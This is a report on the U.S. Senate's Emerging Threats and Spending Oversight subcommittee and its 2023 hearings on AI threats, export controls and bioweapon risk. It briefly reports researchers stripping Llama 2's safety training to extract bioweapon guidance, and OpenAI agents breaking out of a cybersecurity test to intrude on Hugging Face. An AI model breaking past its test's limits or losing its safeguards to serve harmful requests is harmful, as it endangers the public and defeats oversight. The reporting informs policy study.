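# The Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight and Artificial Intelligence, 2023–2024

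## The subcommittee's remit, powers and members

The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight was a seven-member panel of the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC, or the full committee). It existed from 2021 until the start of 2025, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, chaired it throughout. Its senior Republican during the 118th Congress (January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025) was Mitt Romney of Utah. Most of its work dealt with old government computers, pandemic fraud and fentanyl rather than artificial intelligence (AI). But in September 2023 it held one hearing mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, and a December 2024 Senate bill cites that hearing.

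The Senate does its detailed work in committees. Its standing rules assign each committee a field, and a committee can assign part of that field to a subcommittee, a smaller group of its members. The party that controls the Senate normally has the most seats on both and supplies the chair, who chooses the subjects of hearings and presides. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party. In HSGAC, the ranking member has some power because they can slow down a subpoena.

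Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the full Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the 118th Congress, with Rand Paul of Kentucky as ranking member. The committee's *Peters & Paul Announce Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Subcommittee Chairs* lists its three subcommittees. The oldest and strongest was the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can investigate companies as well as agencies on a very broad range of subjects. Another dealt with government operations and the border. Hassan's panel covered new threats and wasteful spending.

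### What the remit covered

*Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), the Senate committee's report on two years of its work, contains the fullest statement of the subcommittee's remit. The statement is one sentence with seven parts, none of which mentions AI.

The subcommittee's remit begins with preventing waste, fraud and abuse in federal spending. This could cover AI if an agency bought a system that did not work or used one to catch fraud. In practice, the full committee kept oversight of AI purchasing for itself and held a hearing on it on September 14, 2023, five days before the subcommittee's own AI hearing.

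AI fits most easily into the part of the subcommittee's remit that deals with threats. The subcommittee was to identify and examine "emerging national and economic security threats", a phrase broad enough to cover nearly anything new. It was also to examine how ready the federal government was for terrorism, climate change, disruptive technologies, disinformation and misinformation, and attacks with explosives or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI falls most obviously under "disruptive technologies", but the entry on disinformation covers forged video. The entry on weapons would also have covered much of the worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which was that they might help someone make a biological weapon. All of this concerns federal preparedness. Like every congressional committee, the subcommittee had no power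 to license or regulate the companies that build AI.

HSGAC's duty under Senate Rule XXV to oversee the "organization and management of United States nuclear export policy" does not extend to computer chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export controls on advanced chips, the legal limits on selling them abroad, and the Senate's rules send legislation on export controls to the Banking Committee. The subcommittee still looked at whether agencies were enforcing existing law on chip exports. So did the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose majority staff urged BIS in December 2024 to rely less on voluntary compliance by semiconductor companies.

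The remit also included improving coordination among federal agencies, state, local, territorial and tribal governments, and private companies in preparing for emerging threats. This would cover an arrangement for AI developers to warn the government about a dangerous model. The subcommittee also oversaw how the Department of Homeland Security, which screens travelers and guards the border, protected civil rights and civil liberties. Facial recognition would have been a natural subject for that oversight, but none of the subcommittee's nine hearings in the 118th Congress covered it.

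The last item, modernizing federal information technology, overlaps with AI most directly, since an AI tool in a government office is federal information technology. Here too the full committee acted first, holding a hearing on AI in government in May 2023. No written rule seems to have divided the work, but the division was fairly clear. Peters's full committee handled the government's own use of AI, and Hassan's subcommittee handled AI as a threat from outside.

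Jurisdiction over AI was also divided among committees outside HSGAC. The Senate's rules give science and technology policy to the Commerce Committee and military matters to Armed Services, so a bill to regulate AI developers could easily have gone to Commerce without passing through Hassan's subcommittee. Both committees have remained involved in AI. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing published as *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*. At a 2026 Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, called for the federal government to take the lead in testing frontier models.

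### What the subcommittee could do

The subcommittee's investigative powers came from Senate Resolution 59 of the 118th Congress, which the activity report reprints. The resolution authorizes HSGAC "or any duly authorized subcommittee" to hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, and require people to appear or hand over documents. It also lets them investigate the conduct and records of private people and companies, so on paper Hassan could have demanded internal documents from an AI company. The resolution does not authorize the subcommittee's staff to take depositions, in which staff question a witness under oath outside a hearing. It gives that authority only to staff of the full committee and of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

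The procedure for a subpoena is in the subcommittee's own rules, which it adopted on February 21, 2023 and which appear in the Congressional Record's *Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight Rules of Procedure* (2023). It went like this:

- Hassan notified Romney of the subpoena she wanted. If he agreed, or if two days passed without an objection from him (weekends and certain holidays did not count), she could authorize it.
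- If Romney objected, the members of the subcommittee could still authorize it by a vote, and Hassan's side had four votes to three.
- Hassan then had to notify Peters and Paul in writing and wait two more days, again leaving out weekends, unless they waived the wait or she certified that the matter was urgent.

The ranking member's silence therefore counted as consent, and the majority could override his refusal if its members voted together. This rule was much looser than the Senate norm. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes most Senate committees as needing the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote before issuing any subpoena. However, the activity report's chapter on the subcommittee mentions no subpoenas, and the witnesses it lists are mostly officials and policy experts, who generally testify when invited.

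Hearings were simpler to arrange because a single senator could take testimony. The full committee's rules, published in the Congressional Record as *Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Rules of Procedure* (2023), required at least five days' public notice, not counting weekends, unless there was good reason to start sooner. They also entitled the minority, on request, to call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing. Peters and Paul were nonvoting members of the subcommittee by virtue of their posts.

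The subcommittee could also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to audit federal programs, and it used this power more than any other. The activity report gives the number of GAO reports issued at the subcommittee's request as 13, but lists 16 titles. Their subjects range from veterans' benefits to child care for families with disabilities. No title mentions AI. Two cover related subjects, and both date from the last weeks of the Congress. One is on the threat that quantum computers pose to cybersecurity (November 2024), and the other is on how the Commerce Department had carried out its export rules for advanced semiconductors (December 2024).

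Under the full committee's rules, the subcommittee could consider amendments to a bill and vote to send it to the full committee. The subcommittee's chair then had to tell the full committee's chair in writing that the bill was ready. Only the full committee could report a bill to the Senate, and only with a majority of its members present. Nothing suggests that Hassan's panel used this route in the 118th Congress. The activity report's chapters on the other two subcommittees each have a part on legislation, but its chapter on this one has none. Any senator can introduce a bill without a subcommittee's help, and individual senators introduced the AI bill of December 2024 that way.

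### Origin and members

HSGAC created the subcommittee in 2021, when Peters and Rob Portman of Ohio, then the committee's ranking member, reorganized its panels. It replaced the Subcommittee on Federal Spending Oversight and Emergency Management, keeping spending oversight in its title and adding emerging threats. Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Homeland Security leaders reorganize subcommittees* described it as a new panel "with a focus on cyber". Paul was its first ranking member. After Portman retired, Paul became ranking member of the full committee, as Defense One (2023) reported that January, which left the subcommittee post open for Romney.

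The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Archive of Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight* gives the seven members for 2023 and 2024:

- **Majority:** Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire), chair; Kyrsten Sinema (independent, Arizona); Jacky Rosen (Democrat, Nevada); Jon Ossoff (Democrat, Georgia).
- **Minority:** Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), ranking member; James Lankford (Republican, Oklahoma); Rick Scott (Republican, Florida).

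Sinema and Lankford were also the chair and ranking member of the subcommittee on government operations and the border.

Hassan, a former governor of New Hampshire, had done some work on new technology before 2023. At her first hearing as chair, on the national response to crises, she asked witnesses how tools such as AI could help keep emergency supplies adequately stocked, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Senator Hassan Chairs Hearing on Strengthening National Response to Crises*. One witness, Michael Capps, ran an AI company, Diveplane. Her more substantial work was on quantum computing. In July 2022 she and Portman introduced the Senate version of the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which became law that December. It requires federal agencies to list the systems whose encryption a future quantum computer could break, and to prepare to move them to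 stronger methods. Like many later proposals for AI, the law is meant to prepare the government for a capability that does not exist yet.

After a career in private investment, Romney had been governor of Massachusetts and the Republican candidate for president in 2012. His main work on AI came during his two years as ranking member. In the printed record of the September 2023 hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he remarks that 76-year-olds like himself were not going to work out how to regulate AI. He already planned to retire, and Hassan opened the hearing by saying how much she would miss working with him. In March 2024, he and Peters introduced a bill to set up a successor to the committee that oversaw pandemic relief money.

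### After 2024

Romney and Sinema left the Senate in January 2025. Republicans had won control of the chamber, and Paul became chairman of HSGAC. Besides the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the committee now lists one panel for border management, the federal workforce and regulatory affairs, and another for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The disaster panel is the old subcommittee's successor. It adopted its rules on February 27, 2025 (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management*, 2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs it, and Scott is the only one of the old panel's seven members from 2023 and 2024 who sits on it.

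The successor subcommittee's title no longer mentions emerging threats, but it has pursued an AI company more directly than Hassan's panel did. In September 2026 Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after the company's AI agents went out of control during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which he called the company's handling of the test "reckless".

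Democrats won back the Senate in November 2026 and have chosen Chuck Schumer as majority leader for the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Parties usually give seniority the most weight when they pick committee chairs, Jenner & Block note. Peters did not run for re-election in 2026, and Hassan is the next Democrat after him on the committee's 2025 roster. That makes her a likely chair of the full committee, although senior senators sometimes choose to chair a different one. The new chair can redraw the subcommittees, as Peters did in 2021 and Paul did in 2025, so a panel like the old one could return.

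## The hearings of 2023 and 2024, and where AI came up

Hassan's subcommittee held nine public events in the 118th Congress, the first on April 26, 2023 and the last on May 15, 2024. Eight were hearings in Washington. The other, on cyberattacks against schools, took place in New Hampshire, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Archive of Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight Hearings* lists it as a field roundtable.

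| Date | Subject | Witnesses | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 26, 2023 | Lessons of the Boston Marathon bombings, ten years on | Richard Serino (Harvard), Kerry Sleeper (Secure Community Network), Edward Davis (former Boston police commissioner) | None in the committee's account |
| May 31, 2023 | Old computer systems at the Department of Homeland Security | Eric Hysen (Homeland Security), Charles Armstrong (Federal Emergency Management Agency), Yemi Oshinnaiye (Transportation Security Administration), Kevin Walsh (GAO) | Romney raised it |
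| June 14, 2023 | GAO's 2023 report on overlapping federal programs | Gene Dodaro (head of GAO) | None in the committee's account |
| August 21, 2023 | Cyberattacks on schools (field roundtable) | Daniel King and Richard Rossi (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), Timothy Benitez (Secret Service), Denis Goulet and Kenneth Weeks (New Hampshire's IT department), Pamela McLeod (Alton School Board) | None in the committee's account |
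| September 19, 2023 | Threats to national security from advanced technology | Gregory Allen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Jeff Alstott (RAND Corporation), Dewey Murdick (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) | Main subject |
| November 14, 2023 | Fraud in pandemic spending | Michael Horowitz (Justice Department inspector general), Hannibal Ware (Small Business Administration inspector general), Brian Miller (special inspector general for pandemic recovery), Rebecca Shea (GAO) | None in the committee's account |
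| March 20, 2024 | International cooperation against fentanyl | Vanda Felbab-Brown (Brookings Institution), Celina Realuyo (National Defense University), Christopher Urben (Nardello & Co.) | None in the committee's account |
| April 10, 2024 | Enforcement of export controls | Eun Young Choi (Justice Department), Kevin Kurland (BIS), James Mancuso (Homeland Security Investigations) | Not named, but the controls cover AI chips |
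| May 15, 2024 | GAO's 2024 report on overlapping federal programs | Gene Dodaro (head of GAO) | None in the committee's account |

The last column is based on the short account of each event in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's activity report, except for May 31 and September 19, 2023, where it is based on the transcripts. AI appears in only one of the nine accounts, the one for September 19. It may also have come up at other events, since the account of the May 31 hearing omits it even though Romney raised it twice that morning. Still, AI is unlikely to have taken up much time at hearings on pandemic fraud or duplicated programs.

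The one surprise is that the activity report does not list AI among the topics of the fentanyl hearing. Those topics included new synthetic drugs, and six months earlier, in September 2023, Hassan had asked Alstott whether criminals could use AI to develop variants of fentanyl that get around existing law.

### Why Hassan and Romney took up AI

At a full committee hearing in March 2023, Hassan began her questions with cyberattacks. She said she used her subcommittee to look at, among other things, the risks AI could pose to the cybersecurity of electric grids and hospitals. The exchange is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

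In her opening statement on September 19, she raised a broader concern. She said that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's risks to public safety but had focused less on "so-called catastrophic risks", such as AI that helps terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons. The full Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearings that year mostly support her point, since they dealt largely with biased or unreliable systems and with how agencies should buy AI. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, did warn the full committee in March about AI-designed biological weapons, but as one of several dangers.

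Romney said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He expected gains in medical research and cited a study by the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with access to AI mostly did better work than those without it. But he also saw enormous risks to humanity, national security and jobs, and said that for him "the frightening side has the edge". Hassan replied that she too was more focused on the downsides.

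Romney also had a practical reason to want the hearing. Senators had been getting briefings on AI from "various luminaries" of the technology world, and he thought the subcommittee's three witnesses knew more about the detail. The witnesses testified in public and under oath, whereas one of the briefings, held six days earlier, was a private forum for senators. The day after the forum, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said the public had a right to hear what the guests had told senators.

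All three witnesses were former government officials working at research organizations. Matheny ran RAND, where Alstott worked, and had been the founding director of Murdick's center at Georgetown University. Nobody from an AI company testified, and two worried senators led the questions, so the hearing was likely to dwell on danger. It lasted about an hour and a half. Five of the seven members attended. Hassan, Romney and Lankford asked questions, but Rosen and Scott did not.

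### Export controls and the people who enforce them

The subcommittee's other hearing relevant to AI was about export controls. Developers train frontier models on thousands of advanced chips, so a government that can keep those chips from a rival may be able to slow the rival's AI development. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Allen told the subcommittee in September 2023 that this was one of the administration's two most important foreign policy decisions of 2022. Hassan pointed out that the equipment limits would have achieved far less if the Netherlands and Japan, which also lead that market, had not adopted similar ones.

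On April 10, 2024, the subcommittee questioned three of the officials responsible for enforcement: Choi, a deputy assistant attorney general in the Justice Department's National Security Division; Kurland, the deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement at BIS; and Mancuso, who ran the global trade division of Homeland Security Investigations. According to the activity report, the hearing examined how their agencies worked together and what money and legal powers they needed to keep "advanced dual-use technologies" (those with both civilian and military uses) from hostile countries. The witnesses stressed coordination between law enforcement agencies at home and abroad.

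The account doesn't mention chips or AI, or give a figure for the resources the agencies needed. It also describes the three as having expertise in counternarcotics and diplomacy, in the same words as the entry for the fentanyl hearing three weeks earlier, which looks like a copying mistake. Nearly a year after the hearing, the activity report still had a placeholder for the printed record's number.

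In September 2023, Allen had said that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chip maker, reportedly had 800 people working full time for more than two years on alternatives to American technology to escape export controls. The entire U.S. export control agency had only 300 people, he said, and its budget was heading for a cut after inflation. The government had put export controls at the center of its foreign policy while weakening its ability to enforce them, which Allen called "a grave error".

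YMTC's 800 people and BIS's 300 were not working directly against each other. YMTC's 800 were trying to manage without American technology, and no number of American inspectors could have stopped them. More staff at BIS would help with tasks such as catching buyers who lie about where goods are going. They could also help judge in advance whether a restriction will have the intended effect, a task Allen mentioned. The figure of 300 understates the number of people available for enforcement, since BIS shares that work with the other two departments on the April 2024 panel.

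Evasion through third countries was already a problem by then. In February 2024 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published what it had learned from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. It had picked these four American chipmakers because their products kept turning up in Russian military equipment or reaching Russia despite the controls. Between 2021 and 2022 the companies' exports to Kazakhstan, which Russia may have used to get around the rules, grew almost a thousandfold, and their exports to Armenia grew about 28-fold. The inquiry was about the war in Ukraine rather than AI, but smugglers could use the same method to get AI chips into China.

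In the title of its December 2024 report on the chip rules, GAO credited the Commerce Department with taking "steps to address compliance challenges", a much milder assessment than Allen's.

### The full committee's hearings on government AI

Peters's full committee held three hearings on AI in 2023.

The first hearing, on March 8, introduced the risks and benefits of AI in general terms. The witnesses were Matheny; Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group; and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The hearing began with a quarrel about a fourth witness. Ron Johnson, standing in for Paul as ranking member, wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters insisted that witnesses come in person. Johnson announced that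 Republicans would stay away in protest, and Romney is not on the attendance list.

Givens gave the clearest example of what can go wrong when a government relies on an automated system. Michigan used one to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and it wrongly flagged up to 40,000 people. Some had their wages garnished, and some went bankrupt. The state spent years in court and eventually paid millions of dollars to the victims.

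Hassan asked the panel about cyberattacks, intelligence analysis, coordination between agencies and the effect of AI on jobs. On cyberattacks, Matheny told her that language models were getting good at writing software, which might let many more people carry out attacks that only governments could then manage. He said that defenders could use the same tools and that he did not know which side would benefit more.

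The second hearing, on May 16, was about AI in government. Peters later said it covered how AI could improve public services and how to make sure agencies use it responsibly and effectively.

The third, on September 14, dealt with buying AI. Peters said that more than half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors, and he saw purchasing rules as a way to influence how the whole industry builds its products. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024) lists five witnesses:

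- Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University
- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University
- Devaki Raj, former chief executive of CrowdAI, a small company that sold AI to the government
- William Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center
- Michael Shellenberger, a journalist whom Paul had invited to talk about government pressure on social media companies

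Raj explained why a vendor's test results can mislead a buyer. Her company had built a model to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers in South America. It found every airstrip, so its test results looked excellent. But it also flagged many dirt roads, which made it a poor tool for the analysts who had to check the results.

Hassan chaired part of this hearing while Peters was away. She asked whether the government could vet AI products centrally, as it already did for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a program she and Peters had helped write into law the year before. Roberts thought that would help, although FedRAMP's security requirements had caused difficulties for some of his projects. Romney was again not on the attendance list.

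Peters sponsored most of the bills related to these hearings and had introduced several before the September session. His AI Training Act, which became law in the previous Congress, requires AI training for officials who buy the technology. One of his 2023 bills would have extended the training to all federal managers and supervisors. Another, the AI LEAD Act, would have given every agency a chief AI officer. A third, the Transparent Automated Governance Act, would have required more disclosure of when people are dealing with AI. Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he would co-sponsor it.

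Lankford disliked the idea of an AI officer in each agency. He said the officer's job would be to increase the use of AI, and compared this to appointing a screwdriver representative to find more uses for screwdrivers.

### Old computers and government data

Hassan's subcommittee came closest to discussing the government's own use of AI on May 31, 2023, at its hearing on aging systems at the Department of Homeland Security. The department expected to spend about $10 billion on information technology that year, including about $9 billion to run existing systems. In his brief opening remarks, printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Securing the Nation* (2023), Romney said that AI had probably made old systems easier to attack but might also help programmers replace them.

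He then asked Hysen, the department's chief information officer, whether it would have to take some databases offline to protect them. Hysen suggested starting by teaching employees what AI could do, which he called "a little more basic". He expected more AI-written emails designed to trick staff into giving up information. He was also co-chairing the department's new AI task force, which was in the early stages of examining hostile uses of AI and bias in the department's own systems.

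At the full committee's September 14 hearing, Hassan asked whether old computers would prevent agencies from adopting AI at all. Roberts didn't think so. He advised agencies to start with small, low-risk projects, such as automating office work.

Lankford was interested in ownership. On September 14 he asked who would own the intellectual property when the government buys an AI system made specially for it. Raj said that her company had needed to work out separate licenses for the system's design, the trained model and the government's data. Five days later, at the subcommittee's hearing, Lankford said that AI companies were asking federal agencies for data, and that the government holds a great deal of it, including scans of vehicles and people from airports and ports. He said better AI could improve screening at the border, but asked who owns the scans once a company has them and whether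 the company can sell them.

Murdick answered with an example from the Department of Homeland Security, where the contract for a system he used to work with didn't specify that the government owned the data, so the department had to pay every time it extracted any. He proposed putting such data under trustees with a legal duty to act in the public's interest. Allen thought the right answer varied too much for Congress to write into law, because some data should stay secret, some should go to selected contractors, and some the government could give away. He wanted the officials who write contracts to have better training and enough flexibility to decide case by case.

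Lankford replied that "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. He was more worried that a Chinese subsidiary might buy into a company that already held the government's data. He had run over his time, and the witnesses did not get to address that concern.

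## The September 2023 hearing: what the witnesses said about AI threats

All three witnesses at the subcommittee's hearing on September 19, 2023 thought AI would help people do harm. They disagreed about which harms would come soon, and most of all about whether chatbots made a biological attack more likely.

Gregory Allen worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where he ran the Wadhwani Center, its program on AI. He had spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, most recently as director of strategy and policy. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Before that, he had managed research on AI, biosecurity and other subjects at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence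 agencies. Dewey Murdick ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He had been chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security and had set up an office at IARPA.

### Who paid for the research

Within a month of the hearing, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) drew attention to the funding behind two of the witnesses' employers. The article is mostly about Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it will do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could wipe out humanity.

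Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and supplied almost all of its funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity research in May. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the April money as he chose. He put it into a policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). RAND received another $10.5 million in October, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) also describes as a gift for Matheny to allocate.

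Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature". She feared it would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing AI developers, an idea popular in the network, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Both companies had financial ties to Moskovitz or his foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had testified at the full committee's March hearing, called the worry about cataclysmic AI "speculative science fiction". Politico also reported that in April Alstott had emailed a licensing plan to members of another philanthropic network. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked them to keep it off the public internet.

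RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Open Philanthropy denied that the big AI companies would gain from rules on frontier models, saying those companies would bear most of the cost.

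Some RAND employees also raised concerns about its AI work at a meeting. Politico's Brendan Bordelon obtained a recording of it, and his colleague Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon said he understood that the foundation often attached few conditions to its grants beyond the subject it wanted studied. He objected that so much money for one subject leads think tanks to agree on its importance. RAND's assurance that funders don't influence its recommendations doesn't fully answer this objection, because a funder can still affect which questions researchers ask.

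Little in the hearing supports the stronger charge that the foundation's money determined what the witnesses said. Murdick spent much of his time on present-day crime, although Politico described him as testifying on AI's long-term risks. On biological weapons, which the foundation was paying RAND to study, he told senators that people might be exaggerating the danger from chatbots.

### Cheap drones and forged video

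Allen's main argument was that many technologies have become so much cheaper and simpler that small groups can now do things that once took a government. Nuclear weapons, he argued, are still expensive and complicated to build, which makes the United States safer. His written testimony, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, begins with a peaceful example. New rockets for reaching orbit used to cost billions of dollars and take thousands of people to develop. SpaceX developed its Falcon 1, which reached orbit in 2008, for $90 million with a staff of about 500.

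His first example of a danger was drones. In one month of the battle for Mosul in 2016, Islamic State forces flew more than 300 drone missions, about 100 of them to drop explosives. The U.S. Air Force called this the first time since the Korean War that enemy aircraft had attacked American ground troops. The group typically used commercial drones that cost around $650. In Ukraine, soldiers were using a $1,000 drone and a $100 grenade to destroy Russian vehicles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

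These figures show how cheap air power has become, but they have little to do with AI, since people flew most of the drones by remote control. AI matters more for defense against drones. Allen told Hassan that many American countermeasures cut the link between a drone and its operator. Both sides in Ukraine were turning to drones that fly themselves and have no such link, and he said the Department of Homeland Security wasn't ready for those. He acknowledged that the United States did not yet have a significant problem with terrorist drones, but pointed out that ransomware was also technically possible for years before it became a common crime.

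AI matters much more in forged media. Allen said he could make a better fake video on his laptop, with free software, than Hollywood could have made 20 years earlier for hundreds of millions of dollars. Criminals were already using the technology. In 2019 the security company Symantec knew of three cases in which thieves had imitated chief executives' voices to trick employees into transferring money, with losses in the millions. Political forgeries had done less damage. A March 2022 video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appearing to surrender was crude, and Ukraine's government had warned people to expect something like it.

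That did little to reassure Allen, because he expected forgers to improve. He pointed to the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, which he misdated to 2015. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on live television by video call and urged people into the streets, which helped defeat the plotters. Allen wondered what a convincing forgery might have done at that moment.

He suggested requiring forgery software to leave a trace that computers can detect but viewers can't see. For instance, a person's face flushes very slightly with every heartbeat, and a computer can detect this in ordinary video. If the law barred software makers from imitating the flush, a film studio could still produce a convincing fake, but an investigator could identify it.

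Romney asked what good Allen's rule would do once China, Russia or Iran had the same technology. "We cannot prevent them from putting a flush on the face," he said. Allen agreed, explaining that the rule was meant for amateurs and petty criminals, who use software that other people write, and that it would place almost no burden on filmmakers. Stopping a foreign intelligence service, he said, would take something more sophisticated.

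That answer is reasonable, but the rule would probably have stopped fewer amateurs than Allen suggested. The software on his laptop was open source, so a skilled programmer could remove the restriction and share the altered version with everyone else. The heartbeat test also looks less reliable now, because researchers in Berlin reported in 2025 that good deepfakes can carry over a realistic pulse from the video used to make them.

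Murdick was more concerned with ordinary crime. He said AI could help novices commit crimes that used to take more skill, help human traffickers write more persuasive messages to victims, and help drug makers buy ingredients without alerting the police. He expected many of the threats from small groups to come through cyberattacks, partly because every new AI system is another system to attack. Superintelligent AI was a more distant concern for him. Nobody knew how to build it, so he wanted researchers to watch for developments that would change the government's plans.

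### Biological weapons

The American biological weapons program of World War II employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them technical experts, and cost about $40 million, or $690 million in 2023 dollars. Officials thought this was roughly the smallest program that could succeed. Allen contrasted the program with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried several times in the 1990s to make and use biological weapons with only a handful of trained staff. The cult failed, but it completed many of the steps. Genetic engineering has become far cheaper since then.

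Alstott thought AI was about to remove the last barrier to causing a pandemic, which was a lack of information. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he wrote that existing models could already help small groups plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected better models to keep lowering the barriers until one person could kill millions. He told Hassan that someone who learns how to build a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material, but that there is no comparable physical obstacle to causing a pandemic. He also mentioned "fairly recent close-ish calls" in the classified record, which the public cannot assess.

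News coverage of a recent experiment with an MIT class had suggested that chatbots could help people without scientific training cause a pandemic. Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, argued that this might exaggerate the threat, because a determined person could already find a great deal of scientific information and basic training online. Chatbots gathered it in one place, which made them a "convenient tool" but not a decisive one. He put more weight on controlling physical materials, and noted that no rule required companies selling custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Alstott also wanted such checks, so the two witnesses were closer on policy than on the size of the threat.

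The disagreement is partly about what counts as information. Published papers are easy to find, but laboratory work also depends on practical skill, such as recognizing why an experiment has failed. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training and still didn't succeed. If AI only helps people find papers faster, Murdick's view holds up well. A model that can help a beginner correct mistakes would be a much bigger change.

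### The $800 claim

While questioning Alstott, Hassan described what a researcher had told senators at a Senate forum the week before. She said his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to explain how to develop a biological weapon. She called this a jailbreak, a way of getting an AI system to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block.

The researcher was Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. He made the claim on September 13, 2023, at the closed forum covered in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). The system was Llama 2, which Meta had released two months earlier for anyone to download. Press accounts at the time said Harris's team had removed its safety controls. Removing the controls is worse than fooling a chatbot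 with a clever question, because Meta can't repair a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered. Meta had an acceptable use policy, but Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) had warned in July that it could be hard to enforce.

The cost is plausible. In October 2023, a group at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

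It is much less clear whether the instructions were any good. Two senators who were at the forum recalled Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answering Harris that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris replied that no such guides came up on YouTube, and that Llama 2 gave more detail than they would anyway. In a later version, Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search while people in the room laughed. Neither version mentions an expert checking whether the instructions would work. Meta declined to comment on the exchange. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, had endorsed congressional support for both innovation and safeguards.

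Zuckerberg answered Harris with much the same argument as Murdick's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had taken a position between the two sides in Senate testimony that July. He said that AI could fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk it would fill in all of them within two to three years.

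### What experiments have found since

Alstott told Hassan that RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. The experiment wasn't finished, and he wouldn't discuss interim results. This caution is somewhat at odds with his confident written testimony, although a tool can assist an attacker without making the attack more likely to succeed.

RAND published the result in January 2024. Teams playing the attackers drew up plans, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This supported Murdick's view, at least for the models of 2023, though the study was small and tested only planning.

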